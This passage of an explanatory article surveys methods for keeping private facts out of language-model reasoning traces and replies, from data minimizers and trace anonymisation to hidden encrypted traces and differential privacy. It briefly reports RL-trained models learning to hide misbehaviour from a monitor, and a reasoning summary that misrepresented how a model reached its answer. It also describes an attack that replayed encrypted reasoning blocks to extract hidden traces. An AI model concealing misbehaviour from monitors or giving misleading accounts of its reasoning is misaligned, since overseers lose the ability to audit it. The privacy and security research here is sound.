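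When the researchers described the task only vaguely, as "health care" or "recommendations", the minimizer withheld 57% of private details instead of 90%. For film recommendations, the share fell from 94% to 35%.

The details a task needs can also give away others. An email address of the form firstname.lastname reveals a name and often suggests a gender. Bagdasarian and colleagues observed such guesses when they let the model answer in its own words, but the guesses are hard to count because the scoring treated any reply except a refusal as a leak. Pet ownership therefore scored only 30%, although the minimizer had withheld it every time and the model may have made up its answers.

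The minimizer's choices can reveal the fact too. If it passes on the allergy field for restaurant bookings only when the user has an allergy, an assistant without that field reveals that the user has none. To avoid this, the minimizer would have to choose fields using only the task and the field names, following the principle of simulatable auditing. AirGapAgent's minimizer reasons about one field at a time, but it also has access to the values when it writes out the permitted data, so they could affect its choice.

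Withholding the fact fails when the task depends on it. Without the bank balance, an assistant can choose the better payment terms only by luck. A separate program could read the balance and tell the assistant which terms to accept, but the supplier would still learn just as much from the choice. This arrangement would limit the leak to the choice, because an assistant that never saw the balance couldn't reveal anything more through the tone of its email.

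### Removing the fact from the reasoning

If the model must have the fact, a developer can try to keep it out of the reasoning trace. Green and colleagues tested a simple method they call RANA (reason, anonymise, answer). The model reasons as usual. GPT-4o mini then finds the private details in the finished trace, software replaces each with a placeholder, and the model writes its answer from the edited trace.

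Averaged over eight reasoning models, editing the trace made answers 3.13 points more private and 8.13 points less useful, but results varied widely. The model s1.1-32B gained 10 points of privacy and lost 3 points of usefulness, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1 gained 3 points of privacy and lost 15 of usefulness. Three models gained no privacy. Two of these, QwQ-32B and the full DeepSeek-R1, consistently take personal details from the prompt instead of the trace, so editing the trace doesn't remove their source.

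The fact can also leak through the detector, which has to read the original trace. The detector can remove only what it recognizes. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) compared four such detectors: text patterns, a simple statistical classifier, a small model trained to find names and other entities, and a language model acting as judge. None was best for every model. The patterns covered email addresses and card numbers but not names, and early versions of the judge sometimes wrote so much that they risked leaking more.

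All four looked for details repeated from the prompt, so a paraphrase or an inference could go undetected. A detector that blocks only the exact secret also lets an attacker test guesses, just as selective refusals do.

### Training the model to leave the fact out

In *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) tried to make editing unnecessary by teaching models not to write private details. They built 350 medical and financial examples, each with a question, an answer and a reasoning trace that omits or abstracts the sensitive details. They fine-tuned five open models on these examples. For comparison, they gave the original models a long prompt with instructions to replace personal details with placeholders and use only the placeholders in their reasoning.

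The test prompts fell into six groups, including questions unrelated to the private details, questions that required them, and attempts at manipulation. The researchers measured the share of trace tokens that repeated private details, and had GPT-4o mini score each trace's privacy from 0 to 100. The table gives both measures for four of the models.

| Model | Private tokens: original | Private tokens: fine-tuned | Private tokens: long prompt | Judge's score: original | Judge's score: fine-tuned | Judge's score: long prompt |
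|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 0.1% | 5.8% | 93 | 97 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 6.8% | 1.5% | 7.6% | 60 | 83 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 67 | 92 | 80 |
| Phi-4 | 12.1% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 85 | 90 | 99 |

For the fifth model, QwQ-32B, the reported drop in private tokens after fine-tuning is larger than the figure before fine-tuning, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

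Das and colleagues conclude from the judge's scores that stronger models mainly need a good prompt, while weaker ones need fine-tuning. By the token count, however, fine-tuning did better than prompting for all four models in the table, and the long prompt slightly increased leakage in two of them. The token count results are also more consistent with Otroshi Shahreza's finding that an extra instruction didn't significantly reduce leaks in the trace.

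Usefulness changed by −3.3 to +0.4 points on a 100-point scale. But the original models scored 97 to 99, which suggests that the questions were too easy to show whether the training had damaged the models' ability to reason.

Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) did find such damage in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*. They expected that if models leak because they ignore instructions while reasoning, training them to follow any instruction about their reasoning should reduce leakage. The training data contained no private information and consisted mostly of school mathematics problems with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it as a bullet-point plan or in the voice of Albert Einstein.

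This training improved the traces but made the answers worse at following instructions. The researchers therefore trained two small sets of additional weights, one for the trace and one for the answer, and switched from the first to the second when the trace ended. They call this *Staged Decoding*.

On PasswordEval, privacy improved for five of the six models, which ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The privacy score of Qwen3 14B's traces (100% minus the leak rate) rose from 12% to 90%, and the model served 83% of users who gave the right password, up from 73%. The exception was Qwen3 1.7B, whose privacy score for answers fell from 74% to 23%.

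All six models got worse at mathematics. Their accuracy on problems with added instructions fell by 14 to 19 percentage points, with Qwen3 14B dropping from 45% to 28%. Puerto and colleagues attribute part of this loss to their small training set and think larger training runs could reduce it. They counted leaks by searching for exact matches, so they may have missed secrets that the models reworded and overstated the privacy gains.

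This kind of training makes traces less useful for auditing. A trace that never mentions the cash shortage is weak evidence that the payment assistant ignored it, and almost none if the model was trained to leave such facts out. Puerto and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning partly because, in earlier experiments, models trained with it had learned to hide misbehaviour from a monitor instead of stopping it. Their method doesn't reward deception, but it still trains models to produce traces that contain less information.

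Placeholders reduce this conflict. A trace that reads "the company's [CASH POSITION] matters here, so compare the terms" shows an auditor that the model used the fact, without stating it. But if the fact is yes-or-no, the next line may reveal it. For example, if the model then writes that it prefers 90 days to pay over a discount, a reader can infer the company's cash position.

### Hiding the reasoning

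A provider can instead let the model reason freely and hide the trace from users, showing them a summary or nothing. This preserves the quality of the reasoning and lets the provider's staff read it. But the model often needs its earlier reasoning in later turns, and storing every trace is expensive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore return the trace to the developer's software as an encrypted block, which the software sends back with the next request.

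*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) found that these blocks weren't tied to the conversation that produced them, and many also worked with other models from the same provider. Even if a stronger model refused to disclose its reasoning, a weaker one could often be induced to write it out from the block. The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, but it was usually about as long as the provider's token count implied.

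Researchers recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, from 315,320 blocks of encrypted reasoning that people had published along with records of their work with AI agents. In genuine user sessions, 64 of the 704 sensitive items they found appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some leaks came from attempts to protect privacy. When users asked an agent to remove sensitive data from a session, it sometimes listed the data in its hidden reasoning first. The users then published records that looked clean but still contained the list in encrypted form.

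The attacks had stopped working by August 2026, after the researchers informed the providers. According to Panfilov and colleagues, providers have largely fixed the problem by tightening their checks, for example so that an encrypted block works only in its own conversation and with the model that produced it. However, the model must read the decrypted trace to continue from it, so someone in the original conversation can still try to persuade the model to repeat it. Deleting the trace after each turn would prevent this, but it would also remove the private memory that models need for tasks such as Hangman.

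Summaries and answers can reveal much about a trace even when the encryption holds. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write out a full trace from a question, its answer and, in some tests, a summary. The training traces came from a much weaker model than the one they were imitating. On a 100-point measure of words shared with DeepSeek-R1's real traces, the trained model's output scored 53 when it was given summaries and 49 when it wasn't. Without this training, the same model scored 35 with summaries and 38 without them.

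These tests used mathematics, science and programming problems, not secrets, and the result has limited relevance to forbidden facts. The reconstruction uses only the question, answer and summary, which the user already sees, so it can't contain more information about a forbidden fact than they do. If they depend on the fact, the reconstruction might make that easier to notice. Otherwise, any mention of the fact in the reconstruction is a guess.

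Hiding the trace also makes the model harder for outsiders to check, because summaries can be misleading. In one case that Panfilov and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.8 recognized a competition geometry problem at the start of its trace and stated the answer before trying to derive it. The summary described an orderly derivation, so a user who saw only the summary would have had no sign that the model remembered the answer.

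The answer, its style, its timing and the number of reasoning tokens on the bill all remain visible when the trace is hidden.

### Restricting the reply

Refusing every question on a topic reveals nothing, but it makes the model less helpful, especially when most of those questions are harmless. If 2% of the questions about a company's finances touch on its cash position, the model also refuses the 98% that don't. Uniform refusal also doesn't prevent thematic leakage in replies on other subjects.

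Fixed formats can limit leakage on any subject. If the assistant must choose its reply from a list of $k$ prepared sentences, one reply can multiply an observer's chance of guessing the fact by at most $k$. With eight sentences and a four-digit PIN, the chance rises from 1 in 10,000 to at most 8 in 10,000. But five replies allow more than 32,000 combinations, which is enough to identify any PIN. For a yes-or-no fact, two sentences are enough to reveal the answer in one reply.

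Neither decoy words nor looser formats such as short jokes offer that guarantee. Giving every reply the same length and delay prevents leaks through length and timing, but every user then waits as long as the slowest reply takes.

### Adding randomness

*Differential privacy* offers a guarantee that holds against any observer, however skilled. It limits how much the probability of any output can change when one piece of the input changes. For a forbidden fact, this means

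$$P(v \mid f) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(v \mid f')$$

for every view $v$ and every pair of possible facts $f$ and $f'$. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If it is 0, the two probabilities must be equal, which is complete secrecy. The usual definition, which Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025) give in *DP-Fusion*, also allows a small probability $\delta$ that the limit fails.

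If $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, no output can be more than $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely under one fact as under another. An observer who initially thinks a yes-or-no fact is 50% likely to be true can become at most 73% sure of it, and one who starts at 10% can reach at most 23%. The inequality between usefulness and secrecy then limits the quality the model can gain from using the fact to at most 0.23.

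This limit has to cover everything the observer sees. The simplest accounting method, which is stricter than more refined ones, adds up the epsilons of successive outputs, so a 200-token reply with a total of 1 leaves 0.005 for each token. Ten such replies would total 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000 and so protects almost nothing.

Differential privacy was designed for statistics about many people. Suppose salaries range from $0 to $200,000 and a company publishes the average of 1,000 of them. Changing one person's salary moves the average by at most $200, so random noise with a typical size of $200 is enough for $\varepsilon = 1$ and leaves the average useful. To publish one person's salary with the same guarantee, the company would need noise with a typical size of $200,000. A forbidden fact in a prompt is like that single salary. Bagdasarian and colleagues also distinguish releasing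 one record from protecting it among many.

*Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) stays closer to the original setting. It runs a model on many private examples in parallel and combines the resulting token scores, so no single example has much influence on the output. This suits a hospital that wants to generate realistic sample notes from thousands of records, but not an assistant with one patient's diagnosis.

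Choosing tokens more randomly can give a guarantee for a single prompt, but a strong guarantee makes the text unusable. DP-Prompt, one method that Thareja and colleagues describe, limits the model's token scores to a fixed range and then picks each token at a chosen temperature. If the range is 10 points wide and the temperature is 1, the guarantee for each token is $\varepsilon = 20$, which allows a token's probability to differ between two prompts by a factor of nearly 500 million. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.005 would require a temperature of 4,000. The most likely token would then be only 0.25% more likely than the least likely one, and the text would be gibberish.

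Another approach adds noise to the prompt by replacing sensitive words with similar ones before the text reaches the model. *SharedRequest* (2026) notes that such methods generally face the same trade-off between usefulness and privacy. *DP-MIND* (2026) says that existing methods have not solved the problem for prompts of a million tokens.

DP-Fusion keeps the text readable by mixing in sensible text instead of noise. The software labels the sensitive tokens in a document and runs the model twice for each new token, once with them and once with placeholders in their place. It then draws the next token from the mixture

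$$p = \lambda\,p_{\text{with}} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{without}},$$

with $\lambda$ as large as the chosen limit on the difference from $p_{\text{without}}$ allows. Suppose that "insulin" has a probability of 40% when the model sees the diagnosis and 1% when it doesn't. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the probability is 1.8%, so the diagnosis has only a slight influence. Thareja and colleagues report that their method gave the resulting text a perplexity (how badly a language model predicts it) only a sixth as high as related methods did.

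The method needs access to token probabilities and one extra model run for each group of sensitive tokens, though these runs can happen in parallel. Its guarantee covers the text but not the time taken to produce it. Each placeholder is as long as what it replaces, so the length of a fact could still affect the reply.

The guarantee also depends on finding every sensitive token. A program can label "two months of cash left" as sensitive, but it would have more trouble with a hiring freeze, a postponed office move and later payments to suppliers, which imply the shortage only when combined. Labelling all of them would protect the fact better, but the assistant could then make little use of them, even for questions unrelated to cash.
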